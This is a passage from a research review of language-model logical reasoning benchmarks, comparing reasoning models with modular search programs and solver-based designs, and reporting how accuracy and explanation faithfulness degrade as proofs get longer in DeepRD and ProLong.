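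Models without reasoning training had also come close to perfect accuracy on the standard version of PrOntoQA. When Qi and colleagues gave several of them two worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o answered 100% of the questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 99.2% and Mistral Large 98.6%. With two examples that showed only the answers, the same models scored 91.8%, 88.6% and 71%. Based on models like these, Qi and colleagues described the benchmark as nearly solved in early 2025. The standard version is easier than false ontologies with distractors, so the scores don't transfer directly, but on the standard version reasoning training could add only the last few points.

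The modules had therefore lost much of their accuracy advantage on short problems before reasoning models appeared. In 2022, LAMBADA needed separate model calls to make backward search work. A year later, GPT-4 got nearly every answer right in one call when given the whole strategy as written instructions. This fits Kazemi and colleagues' view that stronger models need less decomposition. However, McGinness and Baumgartner did not run LAMBADA or Selection-Inference on the same problems, so their study does not directly compare those systems with GPT-4.

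Some of the individual scores are also less reliable than they look. API errors and resource limits left o3 with only 123 problems on the bottom-up prompt. By the interval formula that McGinness and Baumgartner use, 100% on 123 problems is compatible with a true accuracy of about 93%. o3 scored six points lower when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, which it does anyway. Faults they mention, such as blank or half-finished responses, might explain some of this. The 2025 paper also reports 40.7% for Gemini Pro on that prompt, slightly worse than guessing, while the two earlier papers report 62% for what seem to be the same responses.

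The more serious limit is that no problem needs more than three steps. If each step is 99% reliable, the earlier formula gives sound proofs 97% of the time at three steps, which would look near-perfect in this table, but only 80% of the time at 22 steps. Qi and colleagues found a much steeper fall when they made the proofs longer and the rules more complex. On the hard part of their benchmark, ProverQA, where problems need six to nine steps, GPT-4o scored 50% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56.4%. Newer tests such as DeepRD and ProLong measure whether reasoning models stay accurate as proofs get longer.

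### Complete steps in the right order

McGinness and Baumgartner also compared each response with PrOntoQA's gold proof. A response is complete if it contains every fact and rule in that proof. To check the order, a program reads through the response, crossing off the next item in the gold proof whenever it appears, and passes the response if it crosses off every item. For the top-down prompt, the program uses the gold proof in reverse order. McGinness and Baumgartner call the order score "faithfulness", but it measures whether a model followed the requested strategy. A response could pass without being causally faithful.

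Neither score measures step validity. The program ignores anything between two items in the gold proof, so a response could pass even if it inserted an invented claim that Ada is red between the two steps of the Ada proof. A complete response in the right order probably contains a valid proof, but a reader may have to separate it from other material.

The paper reports both scores only for correct answers. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, but only 1% of its correct responses were complete, because it wrote almost nothing. The share of correct responses that were complete was 59.7% for Llama 3.1, 90.6% for GPT-4o, 99% for R1 and 99.3% for o3. The bottom-up prompt removed most of this difference, raising GPT-4 to 96.3%. Reasoning models show their steps by default, but users could already get them from GPT-4 by asking.

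The reasoning models' clearest advantage was in following the top-down strategy. R1 put the steps in the requested order in 96.7% of its correct responses, compared with 79.3% for Claude 3 Opus, 72% for GPT-4o, 68% for Llama 3.1 and 45.7% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was most accurate when told to use this strategy, yet fewer than half of its correct responses visibly followed it. The instructions may have helped it in some other way, but its written steps are poor evidence of how it searched.

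The scores leave out wrong answers, so they can't show whether complete reasoning makes a right answer more likely. The two earlier papers address this. In the first round, McGinness and Baumgartner found a correlation below 0.3 between complete reasoning and a correct answer for every model, and close to zero in half the cases. With the bottom-up prompt, GPT-4's correct responses contained on average 98% of the facts in the gold proof, and its wrong responses contained 97%, though there were only 12 wrong responses.

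*Reasoning Stalls* reports a weak to medium positive correlation for the 2024 models, and McGinness and Baumgartner suggest that the reasoning may become more trustworthy if the trend continues. The correlation is an unreliable guide to this because a model that is right 95% of the time gives few wrong answers to compare, and it can't be calculated for a model that is always right. The 2025 paper doesn't report the correlation for the reasoning models.

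The order score also depends heavily on the grader. In *Reasoning Stalls*, where a language-processing library extracted the steps, Claude 3 Opus rarely passed on the bottom-up prompt because it listed the rules before the facts. In the 2025 paper, Claude passes 96.3% of the time on the same prompt, with the same accuracy and average response length, so the responses are probably the same ones. But McGinness and Baumgartner had changed the grading, now using 118 hand-written text patterns and reviewing 835 responses themselves. The newer method is probably better, but a score that can change this much with the grader should be interpreted cautiously.

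It is also unclear whether o3's scores cover its chain of thought. *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that users can read R1's chain of thought but not that of OpenAI's o1. If o3's was also hidden in this study, its near-perfect completeness score describes only the explanation it gave with its answer, which it may have written after reaching that answer in the hidden text.

A language model may keep writing out reasoning steps after it has settled on an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity to estimate when it had committed to the correct answer, and compared this with when the text first stated that answer. On PrOntoQA, the two agreed at only 52.9% of steps for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, and at 67.8% for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The method only approximates what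 a model has committed to, and at 14 billion parameters the two kinds of model barely differed. Still, the result is a reason not to treat complete steps as a record of how the model reached its answer.

### Small models that translate for a solver

The 2025 paper also tests a design in which a small language model only translates the problem, and the symbolic solver Z3 does the reasoning. The translators were Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Falcon 3 (10 billion), from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Each model rewrote the English in a fixed form, such as "For all x, if x is a Sheep, then x is a Feline", which an ordinary program then converted into Z3's input language.

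To find out whether Alex is luminous, the program gives Z3 the translated premises and the claim that Alex is not luminous. If these can't all be true together, Alex must be luminous. In the versions with repair, the program also runs Z3 with the claim that Alex is luminous. Because PrOntoQA has no "unknown" answers, exactly one of the two runs should end in a contradiction. If both give the same result, the translation contains an error, and the language model gets a second attempt. This check catches a missing rule that breaks the proof, but it can miss a dropped "not", which may only change the answer from "true" to "false".

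Accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% across the three models and three versions of the set-up. Every version was more accurate than R1 was with any of its prompts, while using a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card.

McGinness and Baumgartner estimate the cost in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A common approximation is 2*Nn*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *n* is the total number of tokens in the prompt and the response. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and, with three worked examples in the prompt, handled 1,888 tokens per problem on average:

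2 × 14,000,000,000 × 1,888 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs

A more detailed calculation, which counts the operations in each part of the network, came within 10% of the approximation for every model. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. On the prompt where it used the least compute, it needed about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per problem, nearly three times as many as Phi-4. Llama 3.1 wrote far less than R1 but uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token, so its bottom-up responses took about four times as much compute as R1's.

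The paper estimates that the solver design uses about 20% as much computation as R1. This matches the versions with one worked example, which used 18% to 24% of the computation R1 used with the prompt that required the least. With three examples, the range was 25% to 36%. Z3 itself added less than half a second of CPU time per problem, nearly all of it for starting up and reading the input. No comparable estimate is available for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two most accurate reasoning models, because their developers do not publish parameter counts.

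The saving is real for these problems, but they suit the design unusually well. McGinness and Baumgartner call them toy examples that a solver could handle very easily, so translation is the only difficult part, and PrOntoQA's sentences follow a few templates. The translation prompt also includes warnings against the most common mistakes in earlier translations, such as writing "Cows are Angry" without "for all x". When they replaced the names in the problems, Gemma 3 stayed at 100% and Phi-4 fell only to 99.3%, but Falcon 3 fell from 99.7% to 93%. They take this as a sign of contamination in Falcon 3, though a weak translator might also have more trouble with unfamiliar words.

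As tested, the solver design also returns only an answer. The answer is causally faithful in the sense that it follows from the formulas by fixed rules, but to check it, a reader has to compare the formulas with the English and would also need Z3 to print a proof. Later work such as *Hybrid Reasoning* instead uses the solver to check the steps that a language model writes.

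## LogicTree against o3-mini: a search program around an ordinary model

In *LogicTree*, He and Roy (2025) directly compared the two kinds of reasoner. They wrote a search program around GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, and tested it against OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini. The program produced more correct proofs than either. They also ran Selection-Inference and LAMBADA with GPT-4o, which helps show why the program did better.

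### The search on the Ada problem

LogicTree works forward from the given facts. It makes four kinds of model call and stores every given or derived fact in a list called the fact repository. If it starts from "Ada is quiet", the question "Is Ada heavy?" goes like this:

1. A verification call compares each of the two given facts with "Ada is heavy". Neither settles the question.
2. A forward selection call receives "Ada is quiet" and all the rules, and returns every rule whose conditions this fact meets at least partly. Here that is only Rule 1 (quiet things are smooth).
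3. A derivation call receives the fact and the rule and concludes that Ada is smooth. After another verification call, the program stores the new fact.
4. The search continues from "Ada is smooth". Forward selection returns Rule 2 (things that are both smooth and cold are heavy), but the derivation call reports that a condition is missing. A backward selection call works out that the missing fact is "Ada is cold" and finds it in the repository.
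5. A second derivation call, now with both facts, concludes that Ada is heavy. Verification confirms the match, and the program returns "true".

That makes ten calls for a two-step proof, where Selection-Inference would need four, but each call does less. A Selection-Inference call must find Rule 2 and both of its facts at once, and there are 450 ways to choose one rule and two facts from ten rules and ten facts. LogicTree starts with one fact, goes through the ten rules, and then looks for the missing fact among the other nine. He and Roy describe this as turning a combinatorial search into a linear one. That is true of the task, although the model still reads the whole list of rules in one call and may not check the rules one by one.

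Each derivation call receives at most one rule, so it can add at most one conclusion. If the repository already contains that conclusion, the program abandons the branch, which prevents the repetition that held back Selection-Inference. All later branches can also use the facts that a branch adds to the repository.

The program decides what to try first without calling the model. It uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to identify the subject and predicate of each sentence. It tries facts about the question's subject first, ranked by their overlap with the rules. A fact scores 0.25 for each rule that shares its subject, 0.25 for each that shares its predicate and 0.5 for each that shares its subject-predicate pair. "Ada is quiet" shares a word with Rule 1 and "Ada is cold" shares one with Rule 2, so they tie at 0.25. If the program had started from "Ada is cold", it would have reached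 a dead end at Rule 2, because the repository did not yet contain "Ada is smooth", and then moved on to "Ada is quiet". The program orders the selected rules by their overlap with the question.

For "Is Ada red?", the program has to derive everything it can reach before it returns "unknown", whereas LAMBADA's backward search stops almost at once. The program also returns "unknown" after 80 calls, so this answer may mean that the search finished without finding an answer or that it ran out of calls.

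LogicTree hides the question from the model more thoroughly than Selection-Inference did. Only the verification call receives it, so the model can't choose premises to fit a predetermined answer. In LogicTree's failed ProofWriter proofs, He and Roy found no made-up premises, which they credit to this restriction. The ordering program also uses the question, but only to order the search, and the order affects the answer only if the calls run out.

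### Where the accuracy came from

He and Roy used 1,790 problems from five datasets, all with "true", "false" or "unknown" as the answer:

- 600 came from ProofWriter's open-world version, at depth five.
- 600 came from ParaRules, which has similar rule bases that people had paraphrased into more natural English.
- 240 came from RobustLR, which tests words such as "and" and "or" and reasoning from a rule's negated conclusion.
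- 200 were four-step problems from PrOntoQA-OOD, a more varied successor to PrOntoQA.
- 150 came from LogicNLI, which has many premises and many paths, only one of which leads to the proof.

The LogicTree paper measures proof accuracy, checked by hand. A proof counts as correct if every step in the chain that settles the question is valid, whatever else the system tried. This measure accepts any valid proof, not just one that matches a gold proof, but it doesn't quite fit questions whose answer is "unknown", because they have no such chain to check.

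Tree of thoughts is a general method in which the model proposes several possible next steps and a program searches the resulting tree. The results with GPT-4o were:

| Method | ProofWriter (%) | PrOntoQA-OOD (%) | All five datasets (%) | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.5 | 83.0 | 72.0 | 1 |
| Selection-Inference | 68.0 | 91.5 | 70.4 | 17.0 |
| LAMBADA | 86.7 | 93.5 | 81.6 | 21.5 |
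| Tree of thoughts | 91.0 | 86.5 | 83.1 | 15.7 |
| LogicTree | 97.0 | 99.0 | 95.6 | 20.3 |

LogicTree beat chain of thought by 23.6 points and tree of thoughts by 12.5. Selection-Inference made 17 calls per problem and still did slightly worse than a single chain of thought, so splitting the work into separate calls was not enough by itself to improve results.

Memory was part of the difference. When He and Roy removed the fact repository, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by between 4.1 points on RobustLR and 11 on PrOntoQA-OOD. Search order also mattered. On ProofWriter, a random order took 47 calls on average and got 91.7% of the proofs right. Having GPT-4o rank the facts and rules cut this to 30.6 calls, not counting those for the ranking itself, and raised proof accuracy to 94.8%. The simple word matching did best, with 23.5 calls and 97%. It also helped on the paraphrased problems in ParaRules,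 though He and Roy warn that it may not work where sentences lack a clear structure.

### The comparison with o3-mini

Across the five datasets, GPT-4o inside LogicTree scored 7.6 points higher than o3-mini and 11.1 higher than o1-mini. o3-mini therefore scored about 88%, failing roughly 215 of 1,790 problems, while GPT-4o inside LogicTree failed 79. Llama 3.3 70B, another ordinary model, scored 5.2 points higher than o3-mini when run inside LogicTree.

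However, in the same results, o3-mini alone was more accurate than Selection-Inference, LAMBADA or tree of thoughts with GPT-4o. By early 2025, even a small reasoning model had overtaken the earlier modular systems on these problems, and modular systems needed a new and better search program to regain the lead. LogicTree also needed a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged only 75.7%, about 12 points below o3-mini.

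The set-up somewhat favoured LogicTree. Its prompts contained worked examples from each dataset's training set, while o3-mini received only a short instruction to decide whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, with no examples and no definition of "unknown". This was a reasonable choice, since He and Roy were following OpenAI's advice to keep prompts for reasoning models simple. But a model that hasn't been shown a dataset's conventions may lose points for reasons other than bad logic.

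LogicNLI may be a case of this. The LogicNLI problem that He and Roy print lists both "Perry is not filthy" and "Perry is filthy" as facts. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the expected answer depends on how the dataset treats such cases. If such contradictions are common in LogicNLI, they could help explain why even LogicTree scored only 78.7% there. The dataset is too small to account for all of LogicTree's lead over o3-mini, but it could account for part of it.

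The proof scores for o3-mini have the same weakness as o3's completeness scores on PrOntoQA. The model's chain of thought is hidden, so He and Roy could grade only the explanation that came with each answer.

He and Roy do not show whether LogicTree or o3-mini was cheaper to run. They counted model calls for LogicTree and written steps for chain of thought, but left out the reasoning models because they could not observe those models' steps. LogicTree's average ranged from 9.5 calls on ParaRules to 45.6 on LogicNLI, and each call has to process its own instructions and examples. A fair comparison would need token counts, including o3-mini's hidden tokens, and each model's price or size. He and Roy's claim that LogicTree "optimally scales" computation therefore applies at most to the comparison with modular systems and chain of thought.

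The result is good evidence that in early 2025 an ordinary model in a well-designed search program could write more reliable proofs than a small reasoning model at its medium setting. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning models in general, because He and Roy did not test the full-sized o1 or DeepSeek-R1, and much stronger reasoning models have appeared since. If one of those gets nearly all of these problems right by itself, the search program will have little room to improve accuracy.

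A more useful test today would compare a reasoning model inside LogicTree with the same model working alone, but nobody seems to have published one. The nearest case is *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which tested two other multi-call programs built around Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model that can write a long chain of thought before answering. LogicAgent passes the deduction to a symbolic solver, while Graph of Verification has a language model check the steps. Both were slightly more accurate than a single Qwen3-8B that Zhang and colleagues had trained to write checkable proofs, but they used many more tokens. All the scores were close to the maximum, so this comparison can't show much about how much the extra calls help on harder problems.

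### The same structure in a single prompt

LogicTree changes two things at once. It gives the reasoning an explicit structure, with rules matched to facts and a running list of conclusions, and it has a program enforce that structure through separate calls. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, kept the structure but dropped the separate calls. Their prompt numbers all the facts and rules and shows the model a few problems worked out in a notation that resembles computer code. In a simplified form, the Ada problem would look like this:

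- KB = {Ada is quiet, Ada is cold}
- F(KB("Ada is quiet"), Rule 1) => "Ada is smooth"
- KB = {Ada is quiet, Ada is cold, Ada is smooth}
- F(KB("Ada is smooth", "Ada is cold"), Rule 2) => "Ada is heavy"
- Validate(Question = "Ada is heavy", KB("Ada is heavy")) = True

"KB" stands for knowledge base and serves the same purpose as LogicTree's fact repository. "F" stands for applying a rule. The model writes all of these lines itself in one response, imitating the examples, and no program runs "F" as a function.

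Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 600 depth-five ProofWriter problems with "unknown" as a possible answer and on 500 five-step PrOntoQA problems. They scored only the final answers, so these accuracies, in per cent, are not comparable with LogicTree's proof accuracy:

| Model | ProofWriter, ordinary chain of thought | ProofWriter, symbolic-aided | PrOntoQA, ordinary chain of thought | PrOntoQA, symbolic-aided |
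|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 | 68.7 | 74.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 78.7 | 95.8 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 77.0 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4 | 67.4 | 77.1 | 91.0 | 100 |

The gains on ProofWriter are large for a change of notation. Qwen3-8B scored 60% when it gave only an answer. Its ordinary chain of thought lowered that score slightly, while the structured one raised it by almost 19 points. Most of the gain over the ordinary chain came from questions whose correct answer was "unknown", which the model had labelled "true" or "false". The Qwen3 models were already close to perfect on PrOntoQA, so they had little room to improve.

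The Qwen3 models can work as reasoning models, but their long chain of thought was probably switched off in these tests, since one of the baselines had them answer directly. The results therefore don't show whether the notation would help a model that already reasons at length.

### Separate calls or explicit structure?

Nguyen and colleagues list their GPT-4 results beside earlier scores for two programs that make several calls to GPT-4, which allows a rough answer. On ProofWriter, DetermLR scored 79.2% and SymbCoT 82.5%. The structured prompt scored about 10 points higher than an ordinary chain of thought, and the programs scored only two to five points higher than the structured prompt. On PrOntoQA, the structured prompt scored slightly higher than both programs. For these systems, most of the gain probably came from explicit structure. The estimate is rough because the scores for the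 programs and for GPT-4's ordinary chain of thought come from other papers.

Extending this to LogicTree would require a further test. Its 97% on ProofWriter is 20 points above the best GPT-4 result with the structured prompt, even though proof accuracy is the harder measure. Part of the gap may come from the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4. But a program can also enforce steps that a prompted model may skip. It keeps track of every unexplored branch, and it doesn't stop early because the text so far looks like a complete argument. In one of the failures that He and Roy print, the model correctly derives that the cat chases the dog, but overlooks the rule that anything that chases the dog eats the bald eagle, and answers "unknown". LogicTree would have checked the new fact against the whole list of rules before stopping. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to teach GPT-4o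 to write out LogicTree's search in a single response and run both versions on the same problems.

The single prompt also drops LogicTree's restriction on access to the question, since the model has it in view throughout. The reasoning can still be strict. On FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems about more realistic subjects, the structured prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74% to 65.2%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary chain of thought's ability to use outside knowledge, for instance that the tennis player Novak Djokovic is famous, when the premises don't mention it. If they are right, some of the ordinary chain's correct answers relied on premises that the problem didn't supply.

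As in Selection-Inference, individual steps can be invalid in both designs. In one structured trace from Nguyen and colleagues, the model concludes that Erin is quiet from the fact that Erin is nice and the rule that quiet people are nice. It cites the rule by number and adds the conclusion to its list, and the final answer is wrong. The same mistake could occur in LogicTree's derivation call.

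## DeepRD and ProLong: what happens as proofs get longer

The ProofWriter problems on which LogicTree beat o3-mini have a maximum depth of five. Good reasoning models solve most problems of that length, so these tests can't show whether a model has learned a procedure that works at any length or only on short proofs. Two newer benchmarks, DeepRD and ProLong, keep each inference simple and greatly increase the number of inferences. Both tested only single models, with no modular reasoner for comparison.

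### Lookahead and branching

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, built DeepRD from graphs, which are networks of points with arrows between them. A rule base is a graph of this kind if every rule has a single condition. Each property is a point, and each rule is an arrow from its condition to its conclusion. Suppose that Ada is quiet, the goal is to prove that she is heavy, and the rules are these:

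- Quiet things are smooth.
- Quiet things are green.
- Smooth things are heavy.
- Green things are tall.

The number of branches, *B*, is the number of arrows that leave the starting point. Here *B* = 2, because "quiet" leads to both "smooth" and "green". The lookahead, *L*, is the number of rounds of breadth-first search it takes to know which first step is right. Each round follows every open branch by one step. The first round reaches "smooth" and "green", which doesn't show which of them is right. The second reaches "heavy" through "smooth" and "tall" through "green", so "smooth" is the right first step and *L* = 2.

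Lookahead differs from proof depth. Without the rule that quiet things are green, Ada could only become smooth, so the first step would be obvious however far away the goal was. A chain of 1,000 rules with no side branches has a proof depth of 1,000 and a lookahead of 1. In DeepRD's branching problems, the wrong branches are at least roughly as long as the right one, so a model can't rule them out early.

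The generator keeps only graphs with exactly one path from the start to the goal. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) points out that generators that plant a proof in a problem do not check which of its steps are necessary, so a problem that looks deep may have a shortcut.

DeepRD contains 2,220 problems. Most have two, four, eight or 16 branches (*B*) and a lookahead between 2 and 800, and the rest are chains of up to 1,536 steps. Each graph comes in two forms. In one, the model receives a list of numbered arrows and has to find the whole path. In the other, it receives an English rule base with invented words, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and has to give only the next step of the proof. A single step is easy to grade, but a model that guesses is right with probability 1/*B*.

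### From near-perfect scores to guessing

Rameshkumar and colleagues first ran the models on NLGraph-hard, an older set of path-finding problems. OpenAI's o3-mini found the path in 99% of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 96%, compared with 79% for DeepSeek-V3 and 75% for GPT-4o. R1 was 17 points ahead of V3, a pair the PrOntoQA study did not compare.

These problems are large but shallow. In a random graph with *N* points, where each pair is connected with probability *p*, the average path length is about

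(ln *N* − 0.577) / ln(*pN*) + 0.5

Graphs in NLGraph-hard have at least 26 points and an edge probability *p* of at least 0.3, which makes the average shortest path at most about 1.8 steps long. Lookahead can't exceed path length, so a model could do very well by looking two steps ahead.

In the path-finding version of DeepRD, the same models' accuracy fell steeply at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, sooner when there were more branches, and eventually reached zero. In the English version, where the model had to plan a proof, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64. V3 and GPT-4o had already collapsed at lower values, so reasoning training helped models handle longer lookaheads, but only up to a point.

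In the English version, accuracy levelled off near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four, as guessing would, instead of falling to zero. The full-sized o3, which Rameshkumar and colleagues could afford to run only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, also seemed to be guessing. Each combination of lookahead and branches has only ten problems, so single scores are noisy, but accuracy declines in every model.

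Rameshkumar and colleagues checked why each response had ended, to see whether the models failed because they ran out of room to write. R1 and o3-mini rarely hit a length limit, and they tended to write less as the lookahead increased. Critics had raised the problem of length limits about an earlier study of puzzles by Shojaee and colleagues (2025), which also included some unsolvable problems.

The chains are even better evidence. They require no choice between branches, and the models did much better on them than on problems with two branches, but accuracy still fell when the chains were very long. But when the researchers listed the arrows in the order of the path, every model was almost perfect. The models could evidently handle inputs and outputs of that length, but they couldn't reliably find the next arrow in a long, shuffled list hundreds of times in a row.

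### The mistakes in R1's search

R1's chain of thought is visible, so Rameshkumar and colleagues read 40 of its failures on path-finding problems with lookaheads of at least 300. In 20 of these, R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path. It overlooked a listed arrow partway through the search in 15 cases, missed one of the arrows leaving the start in five, and made up an arrow in two. Some responses contained more than one kind of mistake. In the other 20, R1 gave a wrong path, and the most common mistake was making up arrows, which it did in 16 cases.

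After overlooking an arrow, R1 usually kept searching correctly but in the wrong part of the graph, so one missed arrow was enough to make the result wrong. These failures come from numbered graphs far beyond the point where the English problems became too hard, so they may not explain that earlier collapse.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) reached a similar diagnosis using other generated tasks, including word problems built from proof trees. They describe the longer versions as more tedious rather than more difficult. Models of the o1 and R1 generation still failed on them, partly because small errors accumulated and the models overlooked relevant statements among irrelevant ones.

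How much this matters in practice depends on how long real problems are. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated lookaheads for several large networks of real data, such as a graph of facts from Wikidata, and found that a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile. Nearly all questions about these networks would therefore be within the models' range. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the median length is 16 lines, and a quarter of the proofs are longer than 32 lines. If one line counted as one unit of lookahead, many of these proofs would be in the range where the models began to fail.

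That equivalence is very loose, since following a mathematician's argument is not much like searching a shuffled list of invented words. The researchers partly tested it by taking a sample of these proofs, inserting a small error into each, and asking the models to find it. Accuracy dropped sharply on the longer proofs. But the models also reported errors in unmodified proofs, possibly because the data are noisy, so this result is less clear than those from generated problems.

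### What depth means in ProLong

The hard part of a DeepRD problem is choosing between branches. ProLong, the benchmark from Al-Negheimish and colleagues, removes that choice. Its problems are programs in Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and rules. The rule that things both smooth and cold are heavy would be written like this:

`heavy(X) :- smooth(X), cold(X).`

Each property or relation in a ProLong program has at most one rule. Finding out whether Ada is heavy means looking up the rule for "heavy", replacing the question with that rule's conditions, and repeating this until every condition is a listed fact or one turns out to be missing. The programs have no loops, negation or alternative paths. The main complication is that a rule about a pair of objects may swap their order, so that *p* holds of X and Y if *q* holds of Y and X, and the model has to keep track of which object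 is which.

The benchmark has 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22. Each program comes with one provable and one unprovable query, which makes 2,400 problems. To create the unprovable query, the generator copies the necessary facts for different objects and then spoils one of them, so the proof fails at exactly one point.

Most rules have more than one condition, so the proof spreads out like a tree and grows much faster than its depth. These are the median sizes:

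| Depth | Rules | Facts | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,424.5 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

The proofs are simple, linear chains, as Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe them, only in the sense that there is never a choice to make. Every rule is necessary, so a proof of depth 20 applies about 1,820 rules. A system would need to get each step right about 99.96% of the time to have an even chance of completing the proof, by the earlier formula for accumulating errors. A failure at depth 20 in ProLong is therefore much less serious than a failure on a chain of 20 steps.

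ProLong tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. All were close to 100% accurate on the shortest proofs, but most were near chance (50%) beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 through depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 but scored only 67% at depth 20, which is what a system would score if it knew the answers to a third of the questions and guessed the rest.

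### The drift towards "unprovable"

Half the queries at every depth are provable, but as the programs grew, most of the models increasingly answered "unprovable". In the extreme case of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at depth 22, the model gave that answer to 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its 91% accuracy on the unprovable queries is not evidence of reasoning, because it gave nearly every query the same answer. GPT-5.5 had a milder form of the same bias.

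Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models are effectively giving up. Another possible explanation is that they overlook facts. To confirm that a query is provable, a model has to find every necessary fact, and missing just one makes the query look unprovable. If the query really is unprovable, missing a fact leaves the answer correct. Overlooked facts would therefore push answers towards "unprovable" even if the model kept trying to the end. GPT-5.5's reasoning summaries fit this explanation. When it wrongly rejected a query, its reasoning usually began correctly but then treated a fact in the program as missing.

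An experiment on a related task supports the first explanation, at least for some models. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) gave models scientific papers' reference lists in a 200,000-token input and asked whether a chain of citations connected two of the papers. When the chain contained 16 or more papers, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and three Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every question.

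The researchers then tested a multiple-choice version, in which exactly one of four papers was connected to the starting paper. GPT-5.6 Luna got 68% right. When they added a fifth option, that none of the papers was connected, Luna chose it 85 times out of 100, although it was never correct. Luna's accuracy fell to 14%, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model's accuracy fell from 72% to 15%. Both models also wrote roughly half as much as before.

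The citations hadn't changed, so the look-ups were as hard as before. The models stopped searching sooner because they could now give a negative answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%, so reasoning models don't inevitably do this.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An answer of "unprovable" in ProLong can have a short proof, unlike most answers of "unknown". Each property has at most one rule, so a single missing fact can block the derivation. A short list of rules leading from the query to that fact would justify the answer, and the generator records which fact it spoiled.

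This allowed Al-Negheimish and colleagues to check whether correct answers had correct reasons. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 answered "unprovable" correctly 84 times. Its explanations broke down as follows:

- 34 named the fact that was actually missing.
- 21 blamed other facts that the program could in fact prove.
- 15 gave a vague or incomplete argument.
- 14 gave only the answer.

Only 40% of the correct answers came with the correct reason. Among the explanations that named a specific obstacle, 34 of 55 (about 62%) were right, which is still poor for a reader who needs to rely on them.

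The audit is not very precise. GPT-5.5 itself classified the explanations, and the researchers checked only 10% of the problems by hand. OpenAI also keeps the model's chain of thought private, so the audit covers only a summary of it. The 14 bare answers may have followed sound reasoning that the summary left out. The 21 false explanations are harder to excuse, because the user would have read a wrong reason whatever the hidden text contained.

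DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose reasoning is public, did worse. Only 11% of the traces behind its 91 correct "unprovable" answers mentioned the missing fact. Al-Negheimish and colleagues call such reasoning unfaithful to the derivation. In this report's terms, it fails on step validity. It might still be causally faithful, since the false obstacle the model named may be the actual reason it rejected the query.

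### Depth or length?

In the main ProLong test, deeper problems also have longer programs, and the two are almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.97). The fall in accuracy could come from either one. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 new programs with a maximum depth of 10 and asked about conclusions at several depths within each. The program stayed the same while the depth of the question changed. They ran four models with public weights on these problems, with the following average accuracies:

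| Depth of the question | Original programs: input tokens | Original programs: accuracy (%) | Shared programs: input tokens | Shared programs: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1 | 2,604 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1 | 2,604 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8 | 2,604 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5 | 2,604 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3 | 2,604 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8 | 2,604 | 68.3 |

Program length and proof depth both lower accuracy. Even at depth zero, where the model only has to find out whether a single fact is in the list, the longer program lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. With length held constant, going from depth zero to depth ten lowered it by another 17 points. A statistical model fitted to the individual answers also gave length and depth effects of comparable size.

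The models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so an input of 2,604 tokens doesn't exhaust their context windows. Longer programs are probably harder because they contain more facts that look alike. That would fit the DeepRD chains, where length stopped being a problem once the arrows were in order. Depth also reflects the size of the proof, since a deeper question needs more rules.

The experiment stops at depth ten and doesn't include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, which still did well at that depth in other tests. One of the four models it does include has only 4 billion parameters. The relative importance of depth and length could be quite different for the strongest models at depth 20.

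### A long task that reasoning models nearly solve

Reasoning models can sometimes follow long chains of inference. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models a random list of equalities between variables and asked whether two variables were equal. For example, if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. They varied the share of variable pairs directly listed as equal and recorded each model's worst error rate.

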